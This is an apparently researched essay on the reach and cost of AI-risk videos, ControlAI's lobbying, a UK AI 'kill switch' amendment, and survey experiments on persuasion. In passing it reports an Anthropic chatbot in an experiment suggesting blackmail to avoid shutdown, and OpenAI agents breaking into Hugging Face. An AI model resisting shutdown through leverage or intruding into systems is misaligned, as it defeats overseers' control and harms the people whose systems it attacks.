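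A cheap change, such as a new title, can also raise viewing time without teaching each viewer more. One of Spartz's videos covered an experiment in which an Anthropic chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid being shut down. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and it then reached 10 million views. The new title made the video far better value by Abramovitch's formula, but each viewer still saw the same explanation, and some may have left with a less accurate idea of what the experiment found.

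### Paying for new creators

Chen was already thinking about a training programme for video makers when the ranking came out. In its pitch for the programme, Mox promised "two hours of attention per dollar", based on an estimate of about 120 viewer-minutes. That is a little below the average of the ten entries in the table, which gives each channel equal weight however much it spent. Together, the six channels with published costs got only about 65 viewer-minutes per dollar, because two-thirds of the money went to Rational Animations.

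Mox planned to pay twenty people to make videos full time for three months. A smaller programme, the Frame Fellowship, opened in January 2026. Its first call, *The Frame Fellowship*, offered ten places for eight weeks, with flights, housing, meals and a stipend. One person who got in still asked donors on Manifund to cover travel, accommodation and basic living costs, so the support may not have been settled yet or may not have fully covered everyone.

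Akshyae Singh, who started the fellowship with Chen, reported the results in *The Quest To Find The Next Big Communicators In AI Safety*. More than 150 people applied and 11 took part. They published over 260 pieces, with an estimated 7 million views. That is about three pieces per person per week, with an average of 27,000 views each. Given the 60 percent rule, some of those views may be for videos that aren't about AI. Sixty percent of the participants went on to get grants, contracts or partnerships from groups such as FLI and ControlAI.

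Singh gave neither the cost nor the viewing time, both of which Chen's ranking requires. At three pieces a week, many were probably short clips. If each view lasted 30 seconds, people watched for 3.5 million minutes, and the fellowship must have cost less than $30,000 to deliver the 120 minutes per dollar in the original pitch. It can't have cost that little with 11 people living in San Francisco. At four minutes per view, the limit rises to about $233,000, which is more believable.

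Eight weeks of views probably understates the value of a training programme, since most of the benefit should come later. One fellow, Veronica Hylak, said she would have made perhaps 5 percent as much progress without it. Donors would learn more from how many fellows are still making videos about AI a year later, and how many people watch them, than from either her testimonial or the 7 million figure.

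Singh's main lesson was to "optimize for inputs, not outcomes", by which he meant more videos, more experiments and faster feedback. This is sensible advice for beginners, because hits are rare and depend partly on luck, but it is less helpful to a donor deciding whether to pay for another round.

The second round has 14 creators, chosen from hundreds of applicants, according to *Meet the Fellows*. The organisers looked at communication skills, expertise and how much each person would gain from being in San Francisco. The group was due to start in early September 2026. Singh had planned a longer programme this time, perhaps ten weeks in person and two online, and wanted to place some fellows inside AI safety organisations to publicise their work.

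FLI's own digital media scheme had funded 30 projects in about a year by April 2026, and FLI planned to spend $100,000 a month on it, according to its application form. If it spent that much for a full year, the average project received $40,000. That is less than a quarter of the cost of an AI in Context documentary, but twice Trazzi's highest estimate of what Shepherd spent on Writing Doom.

A much larger source of money is Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee who is one of the biggest donors to AI safety. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises his giving, expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026. In 2025 it allocated $34.33 million, about $29 million of it to work on AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). None of the 2026 money is reserved for video. Half is for a general track, and the rest is divided between tracks on freedom and fairness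 and special rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. A YouTube channel therefore has to compete with research groups and policy organisations, mostly for the $10 million to $20 million in the general track. Recommendations for that track were due in September 2026.

The fund can support individuals only if a charity agrees to receive the money for them, which is an obstacle for someone filming alone at home. It also offers to match donations from other people, sometimes at two dollars for every one, which could suit a show with many small donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains that its evaluators estimate the marginal utility of a grant to each organisation. Abramovitch's averages don't show what an additional dollar would achieve, though the evaluators' estimates also rely on judgement.

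## ControlAI: sponsored creators and messages to lawmakers

Abramovitch and Chen's ranking measures viewing time but not what viewers do afterwards. ControlAI, the British campaign group that Andrea Miotti founded, cares mainly about those later actions because it wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. It pays or helps YouTubers who already have an audience, sends their viewers to an online tool for writing to their lawmakers, and briefs lawmakers directly.

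ControlAI (2026) argues that a country will accept the sacrifices needed to stop superintelligence only if its leaders fear it about as much as nuclear war, and that most leaders have barely heard of it. The group therefore tries to meet every relevant lawmaker, describe the extinction risk without softening it, and ask them to state their support publicly. It expects pressure from voters to help turn that support into policy. In time, it argues, a group of convinced countries could ban superintelligence at home and use inspections and sanctions to enforce a treaty, as they do for nuclear weapons.

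### Borrowing an audience

The videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, according to the Post article in The Philadelphia Inquirer. One paid collaboration with another channel got 1.6 million views, and an episode of Hank Green's science show SciShow that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million.

Some viewers may not have heard the argument that AI could cause human extinction. According to the article, videos backed by AI safety groups sometimes cover only milder subjects, such as how fast AI is improving or the odd behaviour of existing systems.

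Neither ControlAI's summary nor the article gives a price for these deals. Spartz estimates that a sponsor pays $30,000 to $70,000 for a video with a million views. At those rates, the two videos would together have cost roughly $100,000 to $240,000. Sponsorship may therefore cost about as much per view as AI in Context's MechaHitler documentary did, but it is less risky because views on an established channel are roughly predictable.

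### Who pays, and who gets told

YouTube requires creators to declare paid promotion and shows viewers a short notice, which doesn't reveal the fee or whether the sponsor approved the script. ControlAI's own wording is vaguer. On its website, *Superintelligent AI*, ControlAI says that it briefs creators and helps them produce educational content. The summary of results counts 14 videos made "in collaboration with content creators" but doesn't specify how many of them ControlAI paid for. A list of the videos showing the fee for each and who controlled the script would answer most questions about them.

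The harshest critics object to the whole enterprise. David Sacks, who used to run AI policy at the White House, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's poor opinion of AI. Political funds backed by Meta and OpenAI accuse the safety movement of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic, which had early money from Tallinn and Moskovitz. (These critics are also paying to influence politics, of course.)

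RedState's *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026) made a similar charge against ControlAI, which Tallinn supports. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence, and RedState repeated a journalist's claim that ControlAI had drafted his bill in London. RedState's information came from TIME and Wired, but according to the TIME sentence it quotes, ControlAI wrote a British bill and only consulted on the American one.

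The American bill also differs from what ControlAI wanted. Sanders's bill would pause all advanced AI development until a regulator had set safety rules. According to Miotti in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, ControlAI's draft for Congress would ban superintelligence but let other AI work continue. A worldwide ban also isn't an obvious way to protect an investment in Anthropic, since Anthropic would have to obey it too. Viewers might still want to know that an early investor in an AI company supports the group behind a video, which they won't learn from a "paid promotion" notice.

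Green told the Post that he wants viewers to hear a range of opinions. He pointed to unsponsored interviews on his personal channel with critics of AI hype, and with Sanders and a co-writer of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He leans towards thinking that "it's silly to think AI would kill us", though he takes the other views seriously.

So ControlAI clearly didn't buy Green's agreement. His reply is weaker against the worry that which subjects get an episode depends on money. A researcher who thinks bias in hiring software is more urgent may have just as good a case but no sponsor to pay for an episode about it.

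Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, rejected the idea that safety advocates raise the alarm to help the AI companies. He saw a real risk that many advocates are instead too friendly with the companies to propose anything that would hurt them much. That criticism is hard to apply to ControlAI, which wants to outlaw what the companies are trying to build.

### Two thousand emails from a small channel

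Siliconversations, then a little-known YouTube channel, released "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You" on 30 May 2025. The video led to more than 2,000 emails through ControlAI's tool from at most 80,000 views, which is where Trazzi's figure of 2.5 percent comes from.

That figure counts emails, and one person can send several. Across ControlAI's whole campaign, about 30,000 people sent about 160,000 messages, or a little over five each:

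2,000 emails ÷ 5.3 per person ≈ 375 people, or about 0.5 percent of 80,000 views

The true share may be somewhat higher, because the average of five probably includes regular supporters who wrote several times over the year. If a typical viewer wrote once to each of their two senators and their representative, about 670 people took part, or 0.8 percent of views.

ControlAI also worked with Rational Animations, the most expensive channel in the ranking, on a video that had 1.4 million views by September 2025. (The Post later reported 1.6 million views for what may be the same collaboration.) People at the two organisations gave the impression that the video had produced far fewer emails, but they gave no exact count.

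| | Siliconversations | Rational Animations |
|---|---|---|
| Views | at most 80,000 | 1.4 million |
| Emails | more than 2,000 | fewer than 2,000, reportedly |
| Emails per 100 views | at least 2.5 | less than 0.15 |
| People per 100 views, at 5.3 emails each | about 0.5 | less than 0.03 |

At the sponsorship rates Spartz described, each email from the small channel would have cost $1 to $3, and each one from the large channel at least $21.

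The whole Siliconversations video was about sending an email. The title advertised something quick, and the host showed how little time the email took and kept returning to the request. Explainers tend to make their request in the last minute of the video, when most viewers may have left, or put a link under it.

The audiences also differed, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the format. Followers of a small channel may trust its host more than strangers trust an animation YouTube recommended. Someone who clicks on a title about stopping AI already partly expects to be asked to do something. If three or four large channels each made a video entirely about writing to lawmakers, ControlAI would learn whether the rate holds there. Even a fifth of that rate would have brought 7,000 emails from 1.4 million views.

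The email count doesn't measure any slower effects of the animation. But ControlAI wants lawmakers to hear from their voters, and the small channel prompted more emails with about a seventeenth of the views.

### Results, by ControlAI's own count

ControlAI's figures for its first year run from December 2024 to January 2026. It has since published newer ones for some measures.

| Measure | December 2024 to January 2026 | Later figures |
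|---|---|---|
| Videos with creators | 14 | |
| Messages to US and UK lawmakers | over 160,000 | |
| People who sent them | over 30,000 | |
| Lawmakers briefed | over 200 | 279 in March 2026, more than 400 by August |
| UK lawmakers in support | over 110 | 125 in May 2026, "over 125" in August |
| Canadian lawmakers in support | | over 30 by August 2026 |

The group did this with fewer than 15 staff. It had one person each in Canada and Germany, where the combined number of lawmakers briefed doubled from about 50 to over 100 in two months. It has gained supporters in Britain more slowly since the first year, adding about 15 between January and May and hardly any by August, though the website may have been out of date. Most of the briefings after March may have been in other countries.

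Outsiders can check the named supporters, because ControlAI publishes the list. The counts of messages and briefings rest on its word.

### Did the letters matter?

ControlAI says on its website that over 125 British lawmakers support its campaign, partly because they have received thousands of messages from people like the site's visitors. On the same page, ControlAI asks visitors to write to their representatives, so it has a reason to emphasise the messages.

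lgonza (2026) and a co-writer, both members of Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI, give the emails much less credit. They report that ControlAI's British subscribers had sent over 10,000 emails and estimate that these alone persuaded five to ten of the 125 supporters, or about one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. They also say that most of the emails were sent too late to explain most of the recruitment.

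If the 160,000 messages include the British emails, those emails are only about 6 percent of the total. Most of the rest went to the United States, where ControlAI had achieved much less by May 2026. It had briefed 18 members of Congress and staff at more than 90 offices. If messages were the main cause of lawmakers' support, the coalition would probably have formed in Washington first.

Ten thousand emails is also very few. It averages about 15 for each of the 650 British MPs over more than a year, which an MP could easily miss. Friends of the Earth got around 200,000 people, or about 300 per MP, to write to their MPs for its Big Ask campaign, which began in 2005 and ended with the Climate Change Act. The British figures show that a small number of messages does little, but they are no evidence against a much larger campaign.

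The evidence for the briefings is better. About 48.5 percent of the lawmakers who didn't already support the campaign signed its statement after a meeting. When a lawmaker signs the day after hearing the argument, the meeting very probably contributed.

But the half who signed had all agreed to be briefed, and MPs who accept a meeting about extinction are likely to be more open to the idea than those who ignore the invitation. Some may have accepted because a constituent had written to them, so a video that prompted the message could have contributed to the signature without being credited. ControlAI could test this by asking supporters in a randomly chosen half of constituencies to write shortly before it requests meetings, then comparing how many MPs accept in each half.

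The briefings also can't account for every signature. If the 48.5 percent rate applied to all of the roughly 160 meetings, it would give 78 supporters. The other 47 or so signed by email or before the meeting began. lgonza estimates that constituents' letters prompted only five to ten of those. The rest may have signed because colleagues had, or because they agreed with what ControlAI sent them.

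In the statement, the signatories say that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and they cite experts and company heads on the risk of extinction. They ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems, but they don't ask for a ban. A Labour MP could therefore sign it while asking only that the party do what it had already promised.

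### Against eight other campaigns

lgonza and the co-writer wanted to know whether 125 supporters in sixteen months was fast. They chose eight British campaigns that differed in method, size and subject, and compared how many people each had signed up, how long it took and how many staff it needed. They also considered each campaign's advantages at the start. They concluded that ControlAI was at or near the top for speed and had used fewer resources than any comparable campaign.

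The writers disclose that some ControlAI staff founded Torchbearer Community and that ControlAI commented on the draft, and they invite criticism. Much of their information about ControlAI came from ControlAI itself.

Several of the eight campaigns are poor comparisons. The Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up 1,152 local councillors in about two months, Greenpeace collected pledges from voters, and Results UK counts membership of parliamentary groups built up over forty years. The three closest campaigns all sought named support from members of Parliament. The yearly rates below are the totals divided by the time taken.

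| Campaign | Supporters | MPs among them | Time | MPs per year | Staff working on Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | about 46 | 16 months | 35 | about 3 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 246 | 192 | 5.5 years | 35 | 1 to 2 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 | 87 | 12 months | 87 | 3 to 5 |
| The Big Ask (climate law) | 412 | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | 10 to 20 |

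ControlAI's total includes 32 members of the devolved legislatures and about 46 members of the House of Lords. It recruited MPs at the same yearly rate as Zero Hour, and the People's Pledge recruited them two and a half times faster. ControlAI still did well for three people with no contacts in Parliament, but "among the fastest" is too strong a description of its pace with MPs, whose chamber matters most to a bill.

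The best argument offered is that ControlAI had a harder subject than Zero Hour or the People's Pledge. Parliament had already declared a climate emergency when Zero Hour began, and polls showed majority support for an EU referendum before the People's Pledge existed. But hardly any British politician had said anything about superintelligence in 2024.

MPs can also find it easier to sign when an issue is new. An MP who took a side on the EU risked angering voters and party whips, but no party had a firm line on superintelligence, and few voters would have punished an MP for worrying about it. If the parties start fighting over the subject, signing will become riskier and the campaign may find it harder to recruit MPs.

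The comparison also counts staff rather than money, so it only weakly supports the writers' conclusion that ControlAI is among the most cost-effective uses of a donation. Their other data suggest that a larger obstacle is the AI industry's greater access to ministers. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, British ministers held at least 530 recorded meetings with the industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI. The writers warn that this isn't a like-for-like comparison, since ControlAI concentrates on ordinary members of Parliament, but the gap still matters because ministers decide which bills get through.

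### The kill switch

ControlAI first tried to turn its support among lawmakers into legislation on 18 March 2026, when the Labour MP Alex Sobel, a ControlAI supporter, tabled an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The amendment was drafted with the group's input, and eleven MPs backed it. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reported that the government had not endorsed it.

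Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) gives the full text. A minister could order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system running in one, if AI had helped to compromise an important network and the result threatened a catastrophe. Operators would have to hold regular drills and install the equipment needed to carry out such an order. The minister would have to explain any shutdown to Parliament within a week. The government would report every six months on possible causes of such emergencies, including "superintelligent AI".

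The kill switch amendment was grouped with many others when MPs debated the bill on 16 June. According to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), they voted on three proposals that day, but not on the kill switch. The bill then passed its final Commons stage without it.

Lord Clement-Jones, another ControlAI supporter, proposed a kill switch again in the House of Lords. The government resisted, saying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", as Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* reports. That is a fair objection, because an order to a British data centre wouldn't shut down a copy of the same system running in Texas. A kill switch could still be useful when the dangerous copy is in Britain.

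In October the government proposed its own AI amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says it would help officials understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) describes it as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. The government's amendment is closer to the reporting part of Sobel's amendment than to the shutdown power. ControlAI may have helped to put the subject on the agenda, but OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face by then, so the government had reason to worry about AI security incidents without the group's campaign.

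### A bill and a frightening summer

On 8 September 2026 Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. ControlAI had drafted it, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The bill defines superintelligence as AI able to endanger national security by disabling or getting around the human authorities. It would also restrict "precursors", resources that could help someone build such a system.

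Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that they included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. Their request is a stronger sign of commitment than the earlier statement because the government opposes the ban. ControlAI had about 93 supporters in Westminster in May, so most of them may have been willing to go further than the statement.

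The government said the bill was not the right approach. Parliament scheduled the next debate for 13 November. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described this one as unlikely to get much further. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced their American bills in late September. Both went to committee, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026), and neither has become law.

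An obvious explanation for the sudden interest in Washington is a viral warning from Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, rather than the videos. In early September he warned that the company and its rivals were building systems they wouldn't be able to control. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* describes a rush of proposals from both parties that week. One policy adviser said that most politicians had never heard from such a researcher before. Even Miotti credits Coxon's warning with getting lawmakers' attention, after a summer in which the attack on Hugging Face had already frightened many people.

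These events came too late to explain the 125 British supporters, who had signed by early May, or to inspire ControlAI's work on a ban. Miotti says the group had been showing its American draft to congressional offices for months, so it had a text ready when frightened lawmakers looked for something to propose.

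## Experiments on whether exposure changes people's views

An experiment can show whether a video changed what people believe. A researcher could recruit 2,000 people and randomly assign half to watch AI in Context's third documentary and half to watch a film of the same length about volcanoes. Two months later, the researcher would ask everyone how likely AI is to cause human extinction and check how many people in each group had written to a lawmaker.

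The coin makes the two groups alike on average at the start, whereas people who choose a documentary about AI risk are often worried already. The volcano group shows what would have happened anyway, since both groups live through the same two months of news:

effect = average answer in the documentary group − average answer in the volcano group

The wait matters because answers given straight after a video tend to exaggerate its effect. Viewers can usually guess what the researcher hopes to find, and they may feel awkward giving the same answer as before when they have just watched half an hour about extinction. The subject is also fresh in their minds, just as many people asked to list threats to humanity right after a film about volcanoes will list volcanoes. Viewers also haven't had time to forget the video or hear a friend's objections to it.

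The researcher counts letters because saying in a survey that you are worried takes no effort. Most studies of extinction messages have had at most two of these features: random assignment, a comparison group, a later follow-up and a measure of behaviour.

### Ten groups of fifty

In December 2022 Alexia Georgiadis surveyed 500 Americans and Dutch people for the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to make the public aware of existential risks. She ran ten surveys of 50 people each, asking the same questions before and after participants saw news articles or videos about AI and extinction. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent.

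She also asked people to rank the events most likely to end humanity. Afterwards, an average of 40 percent either ranked AI higher or mentioned it for the first time. This result is hard to interpret, because people who have just read about AI will have it in mind when they write their list. The percentage estimates are somewhat better evidence, since people had to revise a number they had given a few minutes earlier. But there was no comparison group, so we can't tell how much of the 6.8-point rise came from participants wanting to please the researcher.

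Georgiadis did not test how long the change lasted. She cited earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted, which would leave a rise of three or four points. A reader also warned that people on Prolific, the website where she recruited participants, are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74 percent of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump.

The videos raised estimates by 4.8 points more than the articles did, but the videos and articles had different content, and one of the most effective videos was a CNN clip featuring Stephen Hawking. Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues compared video with text in two large randomised experiments, reported in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*. People were more likely to believe that an event had happened if they saw it on video, but video was only slightly better than text at changing their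 attitudes. The Observatory's clips may therefore have done well because of who was in them and what they said.

The follow-up study, the Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News*, tested seven news items on 350 Americans in April 2023. Yudkowsky's TIME article raised the average estimate the most, by 11 points. Another TIME article, by Barten and Yampolskiy, raised it by about 4. A Fox News video raised it by about 8 points, roughly as much as an item from The Economist.

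The Observatory concluded that reputable outlets are probably more persuasive. Its figures only partly support this, because two articles in the same magazine differed by seven points and the Fox video did about as well as The Economist despite much lower trust in Fox. Only 50 people read or watched each item. If an item truly leads 40 percent of people to rank AI higher, the share in a group of 50 could easily fall anywhere from 26 to 54 percent by chance.

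The two rounds also show why a test lasting several months needs a comparison group. Before reading or watching anything, about 7 percent of participants named AI as a possible cause of extinction in December 2022, and about 12 percent did in April 2023. (The Observatory calls this growth of 178 percent, but it is 78 percent.) Part of the difference may be because only the first round included Dutch participants, but ChatGPT had also become famous in the meantime. Researchers testing a campaign over those months without a comparison group could easily have credited it with the change.

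### Three minutes of reading

In a pilot study reported in *Effective AI Outreach*, Noah Wilson randomly assigned 100 Americans to read one of four short texts about AI risk. He then asked them whether the reading had changed their concern about catastrophic risks and their support for federal regulation. The study had no control group that read about something else, and it did not measure people's views beforehand.

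Of the participants, 79 percent said they were more concerned and 81 percent said they were more supportive of regulation. They spent an average of three minutes on the whole survey, including the questions and payment details. Wilson thought this confirmed that public opinion is very easy to influence.

The results don't support such a strong conclusion. People are poor judges of how much a text has changed their minds, and the question made it obvious which answer Wilson was looking for. The answer scale was also lopsided. It had one option for being less concerned, one for no change and three for being more concerned, so someone who ticked a box at random would have reported more concern 60 percent of the time. Twenty of the participants were Wilson's friends and family. (In his acknowledgements, he thanks them for listening to him talk about AI for months and wonders whether some were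 just too polite to stop him.)

Wilson also misread one of his statistics. He calculated an effect size (Cohen's f) of 0.228 for concern and described it as the moderate impact of reading the material. But as he used it, Cohen's f measures how much concern differed between the groups that read the four texts. To learn how much any of the texts changed people's concern, he would have needed a group that read about something else.

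The four texts did not differ significantly, either. A story about people gradually losing control of AI scored highest, and an explanation of why an AI might take its goals too literally scored lowest. This fits AI in Context's decision to open with a story, but people also spent the longest on that text. Only 25 people read each text, so a larger study could easily reverse the order.

### Fear, hope and a mixture

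In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, Johanna describes a better-designed experiment that she ran for a master's dissertation at Oxford. She randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. One was the comparison group, and the other three each read a different version of an article on how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, through misuse or by escaping control. The fearful version covered only the dangers, the hopeful version stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed version moved from fear to hope.

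The fearful article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. Among those who read the fearful article, 9 percent rated the risk extremely high on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2 percent in the comparison group. The share who rated it extremely low was two-thirds smaller than in the comparison group. Readers found the fearful article less credible, which weakened its effect.

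The results on policy matter more to campaigners. Johanna asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles raised support compared with no article. The hopeful article raised it most, but the differences between the three were not statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that hope works better than fear on this question. The fearful article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development.

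The hopeful article's small lead in support for regulation did not seem to come from making readers hopeful. More fearful readers were more likely to support regulation, whichever article they had read. Johanna thinks the hopeful article may have done well because readers found it more credible and came away believing that regulation could work. If so, a video maker could describe the danger as frankly as Sherman does and still gain support by explaining what a regulator could do. But she couldn't assign feelings or beliefs at random, so this explanation is less certain than the comparison between articles.

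She also used only one article for each tone. Otto, a member of the Existential Risk Observatory, pointed out that something other than tone might explain the differences. She agreed that the study had flaws and wrote that she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses. When a researcher compares four groups on many questions, some differences will look significant by chance. The fearful article's effect on perceived risk is probably not due to chance, since it appeared in every measure of extinction risk she used.

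People who read the fearful or the hopeful article were slightly more likely to say they would look for more information or start a conversation about AI risk in the next six months. Johanna did not check whether they later did so.

(All her articles were about catastrophe. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) questions whether campaigners should lead with that subject at all, and Neuroscience News reports on experiments that tested whether headlines about it distract people from present harms.)

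### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how an audience at Harvard answered an anonymous survey before and after an event on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected from colleagues and AI safety researchers, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

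About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. The main question was how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies go largely unimpeded, with seven ranges to choose from. The median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%. Kestin and Soares use the midpoints of these ranges and describe the change as a rise from 50% to 70%.

This makes the change look bigger than it was. The median is the middle person's answer, and because the ranges are so wide, it can jump 20 points when a few people near the middle move up. The average rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 89 people, 29 moved up, 6 moved down and 54 chose the same range both times.

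Newcomers moved the most:

| Had heard of the arguments before | People | Moved up | No change | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 |

The 60 percent of newcomers who moved up were nine people, and the 20 percent of experts who moved down were two. Kestin and Soares call the evidence for a downward trend among experts weak. They suggest that experts may have been more interested in Kestin's objections, such as the idea that language models might understand human goals better because they learn from human writing. Two people are little evidence for this explanation, and their expertise was self-reported.

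Attendees reported their prior familiarity only after the event. People who found the talk eye-opening might have decided they had known little beforehand, and people who heard nothing new might have claimed to know a lot. That could produce some of the pattern in the table even if prior knowledge made no difference. Asking the question before the talk would have avoided this.

The audience was also self-selected. They chose to spend an evening hearing about a book with "Everyone Dies" in its title, and 93 percent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question about the probability of extinction was 5 percent, though that question didn't ask them to assume that companies would go unimpeded. An audience like this may be readier than most to accept Soares's argument. Forty people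 also filled in only the first survey, and some of them may have left early because they were unimpressed.

Without a control group, Kestin and Soares can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of being asked again in a room where a speaker had just made his case. They acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to give higher estimates, though anonymity should have reduced it. If more people had wanted tickets than the hall could hold, the organisers could have solved most of these problems by holding a lottery and surveying the winners and losers a month later, since both groups would have wanted to attend.

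Better-controlled experiments on other subjects also find that newcomers respond more. In *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), people spent about six minutes writing a story with an AI system about how a problem might affect their own lives. The problem was cuts to science funding in one experiment, with 1,007 people, and a cyberattack on satellites in the other, with 894. Some participants instead used the same system to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity, so writing with an AI could not by itself explain any difference between the groups.

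Writing about the problem made it feel much closer to people's own lives. Compared with writing about something unrelated, the effect was 0.80 standard deviations for science funding and 0.90 for satellites. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, and 0.80 is a large effect for a few minutes of writing. On science funding, the effect was about twice as large among people who knew little about the subject.

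Policy views changed less evenly. Support for protecting satellites rose by 0.67 standard deviations, but support for science funding rose by only 0.10, which could be due to chance. So people can start to feel that a danger is real and close without changing their minds about what the government should do. A video about extinction could also leave policy views unchanged, especially if viewers already have firm opinions about regulation.

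### Promising to sign and signing

The largest of these experiments tested messages about AI's effect on jobs rather than extinction risk. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in the autumn of 2024. They had published their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. They randomly assigned each person to read one of three statements by an invented politician, or no statement. In the pessimistic statement, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions. In the optimistic one, he or she predicted new jobs and higher productivity. The balanced statement combined the two.

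Participants then said whether politicians should intervene on AI and automation. They could also choose one of three petitions on Change.org, matching the three statements, or say that they didn't want to sign any. At the end of the survey, they got a link to the petition they had chosen. Among people who had read no statement, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene and 45 percent were willing to sign something. The statements changed those shares as follows:

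| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | no significant change |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |

Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces people's willingness to mobilise. The balanced and optimistic statements did reduce it, but the pessimistic one, which is closest to what the extinction campaigners produce, made more people want politicians to act and had no clear effect on how many were willing to ask them to.

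Across the whole sample, almost 43 percent of people said they would sign a petition, but only about 3 percent did. Part of the gap may be due to the survey's design. The researchers wanted to offer the petition link as soon as people said they would sign, but the polling company didn't allow it, so people had to finish the survey first. The researchers also couldn't match signatures on the website to the messages people had read, so even this experiment measured only how the messages affected whether people said they would sign.

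There seems to be a similar gap between believing that AI could cause extinction and worrying about it. In a 2023 survey by the research group Rethink Priorities, which Wilson cites, 22 percent of American adults thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause extinction within 50 years, but fewer than 10 percent worried a lot about AI's negative effects in their daily lives. A video that raises someone's estimate from 13 to 20 percent may therefore make little difference to what they do.

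The petition experiment suggests that fewer people act than say they will. If 43 percent of viewers say in a survey that they will write to their representative, campaigners should expect far fewer letters. A Siliconversations video got perhaps one viewer in 200 to write, though its viewers had chosen to watch it, and sending an email takes more effort than signing a petition.

The experiment is weaker evidence of how people would respond to an extinction message. Most participants already expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, so the pessimistic statement added little to what they believed. Extinction is a newer idea to most people, so it might move them more, or they might dismiss it as science fiction. People may also trust an invented politician less than a YouTube host they have followed for years. The survey took place before the AI incidents of 2026, which may have made warnings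 easier to believe.

### What remains after a week or two months

Battiston and colleagues resurveyed 2,991 of the participants about two months later and found no remaining differences in policy views between those who had read different statements.

This is discouraging, but the effect may not have vanished. If the people who came back were spread evenly across the four groups, each group had about 750 people. Chance alone could then move the difference between two groups by about 5 points in either direction. The study would probably have detected the original 6.7-point effect, but it could easily have missed one half that size. The United States had also held a presidential election and Germany's government had collapsed, so participants had other politics to think about.

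Other experiments have found effects that lasted longer. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Jeong, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) showed people a clip from the news channel MSNBC in favour of breaking up big technology companies, a clip from Fox News against it, or a cooking video, then asked which of nine companies should be broken up. Right after the MSNBC clip, people wanted to break up 0.49 more companies on average than those who watched the cooking video. About a week later, the difference was 0.23. The effect of the Fox clip fell from 0.31 companies to 0.11, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

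*The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* describes older results that faded little. In one study, people who had read a news story in favour of regulating hog farms were 24 points more supportive of regulation than people who had read one against it, and the gap was 25 points three weeks later. In another, an argument about economic benefits changed support for Bulgaria and Romania joining the European Union, and about three-quarters of that effect remained after two weeks.

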